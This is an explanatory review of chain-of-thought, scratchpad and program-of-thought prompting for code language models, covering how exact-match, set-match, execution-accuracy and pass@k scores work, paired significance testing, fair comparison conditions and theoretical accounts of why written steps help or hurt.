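# Chain-of-thought, scratchpad and program-of-thought prompting for code language models: effects on exact-match accuracy

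## Code tasks, reasoning prompts and a worked example

Chain-of-thought, scratchpad and program-of-thought prompting all have a language model write out intermediate work before the final answer. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model writes reasoning steps in ordinary language. In a scratchpad, it records intermediate results in a fixed format, which for code usually means each executed line and the values of the variables after it. In program-of-thought (PoT) prompting, it writes a program, and an interpreter runs the program to compute the answer. Researchers compare these methods with direct prompting, which asks for the answer or the code immediately. They want to know whether writing out steps improves exact-match accuracy on code tasks, and for which tasks and models.

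An exact-match score is 1 if the answer equals the reference under a stated rule and 0 otherwise. A model that follows nine lines of a program correctly and makes a mistake on the tenth therefore scores no better than one that guessed wrong at the start.

The term "code language model" covers both models trained mostly on source code, such as DeepSeek Coder, and general models that people use to write or analyse code, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

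### From prompt to answer

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) defines a language model as one that estimates the probability distribution over text. In practice, the text is split into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or one or two digits. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The surrounding software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by probability (sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

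So a piece of text can influence only what comes after it. That is why the order matters in chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that explanations usually follow a final answer, whereas a chain of thought leads up to it. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) puts the idea into a formula. With X for the task, C for the chain of thought and Y for the code:

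P(Y | X) ≈ P(C | X) · P(Y | X, C)

The model first generates a chain C from the task, then generates the code Y from the task and C together. Strictly, the probability of Y is a sum over every chain the model might have written, but the approximation keeps only one. The formula does not require C to be correct. A flawed chain influences the code just as a sound one does, so adding a chain can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

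*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) begins its case for writing out intermediate steps with a limit of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each pass through it does a fixed amount of work. A model that must state a program's result immediately has to fit the whole execution into that amount of work, however many steps the program takes. Writing the steps first gives longer problems more passes. The written values also act as a memory that the model can use later, and writing a definite value such as "16" should keep small internal errors from accumulating. The text can also show a human reader where the calculation went wrong.

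Exact-match scores cannot show whether the model is reasoning, because they measure only the answer. Wei and colleagues leave the question open. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) denies that the model reasons, at least in the human sense, and describes its output as continuations of learned patterns.

A prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions. A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, usually a handful, for the model to imitate. In direct prompting, each example consists of a question and its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning between them. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a method closely related to program of thought, each example consists of a question and a program, without the answer, because the interpreter will supply it. Neither zero-shot nor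 few-shot prompting changes the model's internal parameters, unlike fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. This difference affects test design. In *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) gave most of their models solved examples because many of them produced output that was hard to parse when given only instructions. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instructions without examples.

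A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, and it often has a setting for how much effort to spend. It may still write this chain when given a direct prompt, so a comparison of "direct" and "step by step" prompts can actually compare two kinds of reasoning. To get a true direct condition, the experimenter has to switch off the built-in chain, where the model allows it.

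### Three kinds of code task

In output prediction, the model is given a program and an input and must state what the program returns or prints, without running it. Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval, a standard test of this task, from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and filtered out heavy arithmetic so that a good programmer could work through each one in about a minute. CRUXEval also includes the reverse task, input prediction, in which the model must find an input that produces a given output. *CodeReasoner* (2025) calls the two directions forward and backward reasoning, and also uses REval, a benchmark with finer questions about whether a certain line will run, what value a variable has after it, and which line runs next.

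Another task is to write a program from a description, as in HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used collections of small Python problems. An MBPP problem consists of a description, a reference program and three test cases. Many programs can satisfy one description, so graders normally run the tests rather than compare the program's text with the reference.

In other tasks, the model fills a gap in existing code, or translates a question or a program into code, and the grader compares the result with a reference. For example, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) uses exact match to score completions of code chunks and whole functions. Another common task is translating an English question into a database query.

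Reasoning steps serve a different purpose in each task. When a model predicts a program's output, its steps can follow the program's execution, and each step has a correct value. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to find the exact step that failed. When a model writes a program, the steps are a plan, and several plans may be good. When it has to reproduce a reference program, even an excellent plan may lead to code that behaves correctly but doesn't match the reference's text.

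### One function, four ways to ask

The following function is a synthetic program from *Show Your Work*, without one line that adds zero.

```python
def f(v0):
    v4 = 2
    while v4 > 0:
        v4 -= 1
        v0 *= 2
    return v0
```

The call f(8) returns 32. The variable v4 is a counter that starts at 2 and drops by 1 on each pass through the loop, so the loop runs twice. Each pass doubles v0, from 8 to 16 and then to 32.

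The **direct prompt** contains the function, an unfinished line, `assert f(8) ==`, and an instruction to complete the line and add nothing else. Gu and colleagues used similar wording for the GPT models. The model has to write 32 immediately, without first writing 16, so if it computes the 16 at all, it does so internally.

**Chain of thought.** Now the instruction is to reason step by step and then to put the answer between two tags, where a script can find it. A good response might run:

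> The counter v4 starts at 2 and falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop runs twice. Each pass doubles v0, which goes from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The function returns 32.

A few-shot version would put a solved example before the question. For the Code Llama models, Gu and colleagues used a function that adds the letter "a" to a string, with a short explanation of why the input "hi" gives "hia". Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot version instead adds the sentence "Let's think step by step", lets the model write its reasoning, then feeds the question and reasoning back in with a second cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". This second stage extracts a single answer that a grader can check.

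The chain above summarises the loop ("runs twice") instead of following the program line by line. Ordinary language permits this shortcut, which saves text but makes the answer depend heavily on one sentence. If the model had counted three passes, it could have doubled correctly each time and still reached the wrong answer, 64.

**Scratchpad.** Here the model writes out the execution in order. Nye and colleagues alternate between the line of code that runs and the state of the local variables after it. Laid out as a table, f(8) looks like this:

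| Line executed | v0 afterwards | v4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| call f(8) | 8 | not yet set |
| v4 = 2 | 8 | 2 |
| while v4 > 0 | 8 | 2 |
| v4 -= 1 | 8 | 1 |
| v0 *= 2 | 16 | 1 |
| while v4 > 0 | 16 | 1 |
| v4 -= 1 | 16 | 0 |
| v0 *= 2 | 32 | 0 |
| while v4 > 0 | 32 | 0 |
| return v0 | output: 32 | |

The model no longer has to work out in advance how many times the loop runs. It checks the condition each time, and the loop ends on the third check, when v4 is 0. A grader can compare every row of the trace with a real execution, not just the final value, 32. Trace exact match requires every row to be correct.

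Scratchpads need not contain code. For the sum 29 + 57, Nye and colleagues have the model write each column of the long addition along with the digit it carries. They tried few-shot prompts, with three finished traces ahead of the new program, and also fine-tuned models on traces. A gain from fine-tuning is not evidence that a prompt alone would produce the same gain.

**Program of thought.** The model writes code that computes the answer, and stops:

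```python
ans = 8
for _ in range(2):
    ans = ans * 2
```

An interpreter runs the code and reads 32 from the variable `ans`. The model itself has written neither 16 nor 32.

A program-of-thought score on this kind of task would reveal very little about whether the model can follow an execution. In this example, the prompt already contains a working program, so the model could copy it, add `ans = f(8)` and let the interpreter compute the answer. Gu and colleagues concede that an interpreter can do output prediction, but they test models on it because they think a good code model should understand what code does.

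The method makes more sense for a question in words. If the question is how many cells there are after 8 cells double in number twice, the model has to write something like `cells = 8`, `doublings = 2` and `ans = cells * 2 ** doublings`, which the interpreter then runs. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) distinguish their method from asking for a single bare equation by its small steps and meaningful variable names. Leaving the calculation to the interpreter prevents arithmetic slips but not misreadings. If the model writes `doublings = 3`, the interpreter returns 64 every time the code is run.

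Some questions need both a program and a chain of thought. In one example from *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, the program computes that two trains meet after 2.05 hours. The answer must be a clock time, so the result goes back to the model, which uses a chain of thought to reach the final answer.

The methods differ more if the counter starts at 50 instead of 2. The scratchpad then needs 153 executed lines. A chain of thought can skip to 8 × 2⁵⁰, but the model still has to produce 9,007,199,254,740,992 without a mistake. Only one number changes in the program. Chen and colleagues make the same argument with addition, where a model that gets each sum right with probability 0.9 has less than a 1 percent chance of getting 50 in a row right. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it is more an illustration of the problem than a prediction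 of a score.

### Where the methods came from

Written intermediate steps are older than any of these prompts. Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues with the idea of solving maths word problems through explanations in natural language. The scratchpad followed in 2021, and the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that it preceded chain of thought and focused particularly on programs. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which put the steps into a few examples and required no training. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples in May. Program of thought and PAL followed later that year. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) treats them as similar methods because in both the model writes Python and an interpreter evaluates it. Reasoning models are more recent, and *Code Reasoning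 for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from 2024 and 2025.

### When the answer is itself a program

Suppose the task runs the other way, and the model must write a function that doubles a number twice. A chain of thought still has an obvious use, as a plan. Pujar and colleagues separate plans in plain language from chains that borrow the structure of code. A structured chain of thought has to follow program structures, such as sequence, branch and loop, or some other fixed outline. For this function it might read:

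- Input: a number v0.
- Sequence: set a counter v4 to 2.
- Loop: while v4 is above 0, subtract 1 from v4 and double v0.
- Output: v0.

The model then writes the code from the outline. It could just as easily skip the loop and write `return v0 * 4`, which would pass any sensible test on whole numbers but fail a textual comparison with the original function.

Program of thought has no separate role in this setting, because writing the program the user asked for is the whole task. It becomes a distinct method again only if the user also wants an answer computed by the program, such as the value of f(8).

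Studies of code writing still sometimes list program of thought among their prompts. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (2026) includes it as one of six strategies for small programming problems, where it amounts to a syntax check on the generated code before the model gives its final solution. A syntax check can catch a missing bracket but cannot determine how many times a loop runs, so scores from this setup are not evidence about handing a calculation to an interpreter.

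## What an exact-match score counts

Comparing text and running tests give different results for `return v0 * 4`, yet a study can report either result as "accuracy". Readers therefore can't learn much from a percentage without knowing the scoring rule.

For N questions, the exact-match score is the share of answers that equal their references:

EM = (1/N) · Σ [answerᵢ = referenceᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) gives this formula for database queries and adds that equality depends on context, so researchers check it in several ways. The same is true of other code tasks.

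### Texts and values

String match, the strictest rule, requires the answer to match the reference character for character, though some graders ignore spaces at either end. It suits tasks with only one or very few acceptable answers, such as filling a small gap in existing code.

Exact match is a poor rule for programs written from scratch, because many different programs can be correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, raise the same objection to looser scores such as BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. When they computed BLEU for programs written by their model Codex, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of keywords, syntax and data flow. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses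 CodeBLEU to track training but never to choose between models. Unlike exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU both give partial credit.

For output prediction, graders usually compare values. A parser reads the answer as data, so `[1,2]` and `[1, 2]` become the same list. In CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues put the model's answer into the statement `assert f(input) == generated_output` and mark it correct if the statement runs without an error. This check accepts any answer that Python treats as equal to the function's output. It doesn't distinguish between `1`, `1.0` and `True`, and it accepts the expression `[1] + [2]` when the output is `[1, 2]`.

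Some tasks need that leniency. In *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model completes an assertion taken from a real project's tests. The missing part may be a number, a variable name or another valid expression. String match would reject the correct number if the programmer had used a variable name.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, uses several rules to decide whether an answer matches. Where the reference is in JSON, a common text format for data, the grader compares parsed values. Elsewhere it mostly splits the text at spaces and compares the pieces, but it also ignores punctuation for one group of contest programs and requires identical bytes for a network library. The choice of rule made little difference there, since a plain string comparison that ignored only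 leading and trailing spaces would have rejected 12 of the 4,361 answers graded correct and accepted 5 that were graded wrong.

### Traces

There are two ways to score a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues mark the output correct if the value assigned to `output` in the last line of the trace matches the true value (they had to relax this rule for one few-shot test, where it would have given a score of about zero). Trace exact match is much stricter because every line and state must be correct. In the trace of f(8), a model that leaves out the last check of the loop condition can still reach the correct output, 32, but it fails trace exact match.

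Even this rule does not distinguish tuples from lists. Nye and colleagues record the states in JSON, which has no tuples, so they write tuples as lists.

Studies also differ in the unit they count. Nye and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model gets the output right for every given input, and each task in their experiments has three inputs. A model that is right on 80% of single inputs would solve only 51% of such tasks if its errors were independent. CRUXEval has one input per function, so its percentages are not directly comparable with theirs.

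### Database queries

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) score SQL database queries by exact set match in *Spider*, a collection of 10,181 questions about 200 databases. The grader splits each query into clauses, such as SELECT (what to return), WHERE (the conditions) and ORDER BY (the sorting), and treats the contents of each clause as a set. `SELECT avg(col1), max(col2)` therefore matches `SELECT max(col2), avg(col1)`. A query counts as correct only if all its clauses match.

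Yu and colleagues did not compare the values in query conditions, because models in 2018 already had trouble with query structure and column names. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) therefore separates exact set match without values from a version that also compares them. A query with the wrong number in it can get full marks if values are ignored, but comparing them also means that `nationality="Canada"` does not match `nationality="Canadian"`.

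Execution accuracy does not depend on how a query is written. The grader runs the predicted and reference queries and compares their results, so a wrong query can pass by luck, for instance when both return nothing. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, make this less likely by running each pair of queries on several databases, 42 on average. They choose databases on which small changes to the reference query, such as `>` in place of `>=`, produce different results.

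The rules can also be ordered by strictness. Two identical strings are always equivalent queries, and equivalent queries agree on every database in the test suite, and therefore on any single one. None of these implications holds in reverse. No program can decide equivalence for all possible queries, so agreement on the whole suite serves as an approximation, whose only possible error is to accept a query that is not equivalent. Exact set match without values doesn't fit in this order because it can both accept wrong queries and reject correct ones.

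The names can be misleading because the Spider benchmark now calls test-suite execution accuracy simply "execution accuracy". The score also depends on whether set match or execution is used. *DocuT5* (Soare, Mackie and Dalton, 2022) reports 72.2% exact set match and 77.0% execution accuracy for the same model.

### Written programs and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues built HumanEval from 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers passes every test.

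The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k answers per problem and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c answers that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all failures. The final score is the average over all problems.

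Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 3 pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Calculating it from the 30% success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this second method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3. As *CodeForge-MA* spells out, pass@1 is just the average share of correct programs.

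The gap between 0.3 and 0.917 comes from how the answer is chosen. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k answers, but a user who receives one answer has no such oracle. A gain in pass@k is hard to interpret without knowing k, because a prompt that makes a model's answers more varied can raise pass@5 without raising pass@1. Chain of thought did this for GPT-3.5 on CRUXEval's input prediction, where pass@5 rose 9.8 points and pass@1 fell 0.1.

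Gu and colleagues also use the label pass@1 for output prediction, but with a different meaning. A given program and input have one correct result, so an answer passes the assertion only if it states that result. The score is therefore a value match, averaged over the 10 or 100 answers they sampled for each question. Input prediction is different because many inputs may produce the required output, and any of them passes.

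When a model writes code, pass@1 measures whether the program passes the tests, not whether its text matches a reference solution. A faulty program can still pass if no test triggers the fault. Gu and colleagues mention HumanEval+, whose makers added better tests after finding that many passing programs were wrong.

### Six answers under four rules

The table applies the rules to six answers. A dash means that the rule does not apply to the task.

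| Reference | Answer | String match | Parsed value | Exact set match (no values) | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2]` | `[1,2]` | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| `[1, 2]` | `The function returns [1, 2].` | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| `[1, 2]` | `[2, 1]` | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| `SELECT date FROM transcripts ORDER BY date DESC LIMIT 1` | `SELECT MAX(date) FROM transcripts` | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND city = 'Oslo'` | `SELECT name FROM people WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND age >= 34` | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
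| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34` | `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 33` | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six answers are right, but all six score 0 under string match. The sentence in the second row fails to parse because the parser expects a bare value. It would score 1 if a script extracted the list first.

The pair with `MAX` is adapted from an example by Zhong and colleagues. One query sorts the dates and takes the latest, the other computes the maximum, and both return the same date if the table has any rows. In the last row, the answer has the wrong age limit, which exact set match without values does not check. Comparing execution results reveals the mistake if the database contains someone aged 33.

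### Answer format and extraction

Reasoning prompts produce more text than direct prompts, and a script has to find the answer in it. That alone can change a score.

In the f(8) example, suppose the model arrives at 32 under both prompts. The direct response is just `32`, while the chain of thought begins "The counter v4 starts at 2" and ends "The function returns 32." A script that extracts the last number scores both as correct. A script that extracts the first number marks the chain of thought wrong because it picks up the 4 in `v4`. A script that accepts only a bare number also marks it wrong. Depending on the script, chain of thought therefore scores either the same as the direct response on this question or 100 points lower.

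Direct prompts have format problems too. Gu and colleagues found that Phind, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, often wrote an explanation before completing the assertion, so they gave it a separate prompt with a solved example and an end marker. Their direct prompt for input prediction tells most of the models to "think step by step", but it ends with an opening answer tag, so the models write the answer immediately despite the instruction.

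*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that 1,231 of 11,151 responses (11%) broke the required format, a JSON object with one field. The graders extracted the answers anyway and found 276 of them correct. If they had marked those 276 wrong for their format, overall accuracy would have fallen from 39.1% to 36.6%.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B broke the format 429 times with high reasoning effort and 46 times with reasoning off, out of about 1,600 responses each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with 18 failures at high effort and 55 at the lowest setting. A strict grader would therefore have shifted the measured benefit of reasoning by a different amount for each model, and perhaps in different directions.

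### Noise and paired comparison

If a model passes 65% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of that score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 164) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 58% to 72%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this kind of calculation by treating the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. A different 164 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score.

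Testing on more questions makes an exact-match score less noisy. Gu and colleagues estimate that on CRUXEval's 800 functions, the noise from the choice of questions is about 1.5 points, while the noise from randomly sampling answers is only 0.2. They therefore do not rank Phind's 47.9% above Code Llama's 46.5%.

Comparing two prompts is easier than these figures suggest, because both prompts face the same questions. Suppose that direct prompting solves 107 of 164 problems (65.2%) and chain of thought solves 91 (55.5%), as follows:

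| | Chain of thought right | Chain of thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct right** | 82 | 25 |
| **Direct wrong** | 9 | 48 |

With chain of thought, 25 answers turn wrong and 9 turn right. The other 130 come out the same under both prompts and hold no information about which is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 34 changes would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 25 to 9 would then be. With b and c for the two counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

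χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 15² / 34, or about 6.6, and p is about 0.01, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one in a hundred such comparisons between equally good prompts. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p = 0.009 for this split.

Someone who treated the two scores as separate samples would get p ≈ 0.07 from the same data and might conclude that chain of thought had no effect. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions. The paired test requires the number of answers that turned wrong and the number that turned right, so a study should report both counts as well as the net change. If 66 answers had turned wrong and 50 right, the net loss would still have been 16 problems, but the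 statistic would be only 1.9 and p about 0.16.

McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question. When a study averages several answers to each question, Miller recommends using the difference between the models' scores on each question. Gu and colleagues use a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new question sets from the original one and compares the models on each.

Exact-match scores are harder to interpret when the questions are related. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compared shorter and longer inputs for the same Python programs. With the longer inputs, 528 answers went from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. These 675 changes are not independent, because seven model settings worked on the same programs and 30 of the cases share a single program. The study therefore resampled whole programs and found that accuracy dropped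 by 15.9 points, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1.

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) runs 180 McNemar tests on ways of cutting reasoning short in code generation and bug fixing. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine would look significant even if no method made any difference. According to the paper, the test covers only the tasks within one run. The paper uses a confidence interval to show how much the difference varies between runs.

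Corrections of this kind can remove the statistical support for a ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Similarly, for some of the settings in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), apparent gains and losses in pass@1 were not significant under McNemar's test. The prompts may still differ, since a small benchmark can easily miss a difference of a few points.

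### Conditions for a fair comparison

Significance tests cannot correct for an unequal set-up, and token limits are a common source of inequality. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) allowed 256 tokens for a direct answer on HumanEval and 2,048 for a chain of thought with its code. The paper acknowledges that the two conditions therefore differ in available computation as well as in written steps. Chain of thought lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solve rate by 28.7 percentage points. The tighter limit on direct answers could only have made that loss look smaller, so the mismatch strengthens this finding.

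An equal token limit can also mislead if it is too short for one of the methods. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested eight models, seven of them Qwen, on maths questions and counted every cut-off answer as wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, prompted chain of thought averaged 90.2% with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The models' built-in reasoning averaged 51.7% at that limit and 85.5% at a higher one. Models that rarely hit the higher limit did better with built-in reasoning than with the prompt. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that Qwen3's thinking mode lowered scores on three of six datasets, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before it answered.

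It is best to use the same token limit for all conditions, set it high enough that few answers reach it, and report the share of answers cut off. A tight limit is legitimate for measuring the accuracy achievable with a fixed number of tokens, but researchers should state that this is their aim.

Nye and colleagues' model could generate at most 512 tokens, so they kept only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose true traces fit within that limit for all three inputs. They tested both methods on the same tasks, which makes the comparison fair, but the scores apply only to short executions.

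Answer extraction should also be the same for both prompts, or at least equally lenient about formatting. A simple safeguard is to have every response end with the answer between the same tags, and to report how many responses the script could not parse.

An exact-match score should count missing answers as wrong. Suppose that, on 100 questions, direct prompting returns 100 answers, 65 of them right, while a reasoning prompt returns 80, 60 of them right. The reasoning prompt scores higher if only returned answers are counted (75% to 65%), but lower if every question is counted (60% to 65%). *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports scores calculated both ways. The difference there was small, since only 49 of 11,200 responses were missing. However, 47 of those came from a single setting, GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest reasoning effort, and counting them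 lowered its score from 25.2% to 24.5%.

A gain reported as a percentage can be absolute or relative. A rise from 20% to 30% is 10 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points but only 12.5% in relative terms, although it halves the number of errors. Papers often write "%" for both. Soare and colleagues describe an increase in exact set match from 69.1% to 72.2% as an improvement of 3.1%, by which they mean percentage points. The relative gain is about 4.5%.

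## What theory predicts about writing out intermediate steps

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect written steps to improve accuracy, and elementary probability a reason to expect them to reduce it. Information theory seems to explain both, but the version researchers have applied to code generation has a serious flaw.

### Serial computation

Nye and colleagues argued informally that a transformer has too few layers to run a long program in one pass. Complexity theorists have since formalized this argument by treating one pass as a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the prompt. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, which allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of this kind can solve at a reasonable size.

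Two loops show what is easy and what is hard for such a circuit:

```python
for x in xs:
    total += x

for x in xs:
    state = table[state][x]
```

The sum doesn't depend on the order of the items, so a wide circuit can add them all at once. In the table lookup, each state depends on the one before. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely believed, then for some tables no circuit of fixed depth can find the final state for lists of every length.

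In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Their results on what it cannot do depend on standard conjectures.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰, so it cannot follow every finite-state machine |
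| about log n | slightly more at best, and still not decide whether a route connects two points in a directed graph |
| proportional to n | follow any finite-state machine, such as the table lookup above |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof for linear steps constructs a transformer that, after reading the input, writes the machine's state as a token. At each later step, it fetches the next input symbol, looks up the new state and writes it as the next token. To imitate a full computer, the transformer writes only what changed at each step, and finds a memory cell's content by looking up the latest change to it. Nye and colleagues' scratchpads repeat every local variable after every line, which takes more text, but the model doesn't have to search for earlier changes.

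*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations modulo a fixed prime. Under the same conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve these problems directly at every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length. If it writes out the working, a model of fixed size is enough, with five layers for the expressions and four for the equations.

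These proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training finds them. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention. Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt gets a model to produce the steps. The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they give no numerical bound for a particular model, and a large model may well be able to work through a short CRUXEval function in one pass.

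Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples per task. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost always right, while models trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. These results support the theory, but the experiments tested training on intermediate steps, not prompting for them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Ceiling of a Task* that if the finished chain is replaced with text that ignores its content, no transformer, however it was trained, can be more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit for the task. They tested this with sequences of rotations, where the model must identify the final orientation from 60 possibilities. Small models that wrote the running result after each rotation were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced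 the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Extra tokens therefore do not help on this task unless they carry intermediate results.

Models trained to answer without a chain of thought could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Because this limit rises with depth, a larger model may not need written steps for a problem where a smaller one does.

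Trained models often fall far short of what theory allows. He and colleagues also trained models to write down only every second rotation's result, or fewer. The models did no better than guessing, although the theorems don't rule out combining two rotations per step. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, given the rotation problem in words, scored at most 3% without writing out a chain of thought. They did no better on an easier version that a model could in principle solve in a single pass.

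Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same gap on a task that amounts to the `total += x` loop. The model gets a dictionary that maps words to numbers, then must add up the numbers for a list of words. A wide circuit could do this in a single pass. Yet without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reach 80% accuracy on more than six words. GPT-5, with its built-in reasoning, reached that accuracy on 2,176 words. Written steps can evidently help on tasks that don't strictly require them.

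A model may also write a chain of thought and only partly use it. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced how information moved through Llama-2 7B as it solved logic puzzles about invented creatures. Some of the model's components took the answer from the written chain, while others took it directly from the question.

### Compounding errors

Each written step is also a chance to go wrong, as in the earlier example of 50 sums in a row. In general, if a task needs T steps and each is right with independent probability q, the whole chain is right with probability

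q^T

If a model handles each step, such as a line of a program, correctly with probability q = 0.99, and errors are independent, the probability that it makes no errors is about 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.37 for 100 and 0.00004 for 1,000.

Sinha and colleagues solve the same formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(q), where q is the accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps from about 69 to about 693. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

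Real chains don't fit this model exactly. T isn't fixed, because a chain in ordinary language can summarise a loop, and a wrong step doesn't always spoil the answer. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of GPT-3 and GPT-4, 82.3% of the correct answers to one set of multiplications had at least one error in the working. The paper's suggested explanation is that the models had memorised the products. So q^T predicts trace exact match better than it predicts exact match on the final answer.

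Self-correction changes the long-run behaviour completely. Suppose a correct state goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one recovers with probability c. The chance s of being right after n steps is then

s(n) = (1 − ε − c) · s(n−1) + c

and it settles at c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, a model would still be right 83% of the time after 1,000 steps. *Faith and Fate* derives this limit but treats recovery as a lucky accident, with c much smaller than ε, and concludes that failure is nearly certain on long tasks. That assumption is doubtful for a reasoning model that checks its own work.

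The other weak assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on average because it is perfect on half the programs and 98% reliable on the rest. Over 100 steps it would finish 57% of programs correctly, rather than the 37% that q^T predicts. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to tokens. They argue that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, perhaps one in ten, while the rest become easier as the text accumulates. In a program trace, the key token might be the one that decides whether a loop continues. They built their model from other people's findings and did not fit it to data, so it shows why q^T can be too pessimistic but does not provide a replacement.

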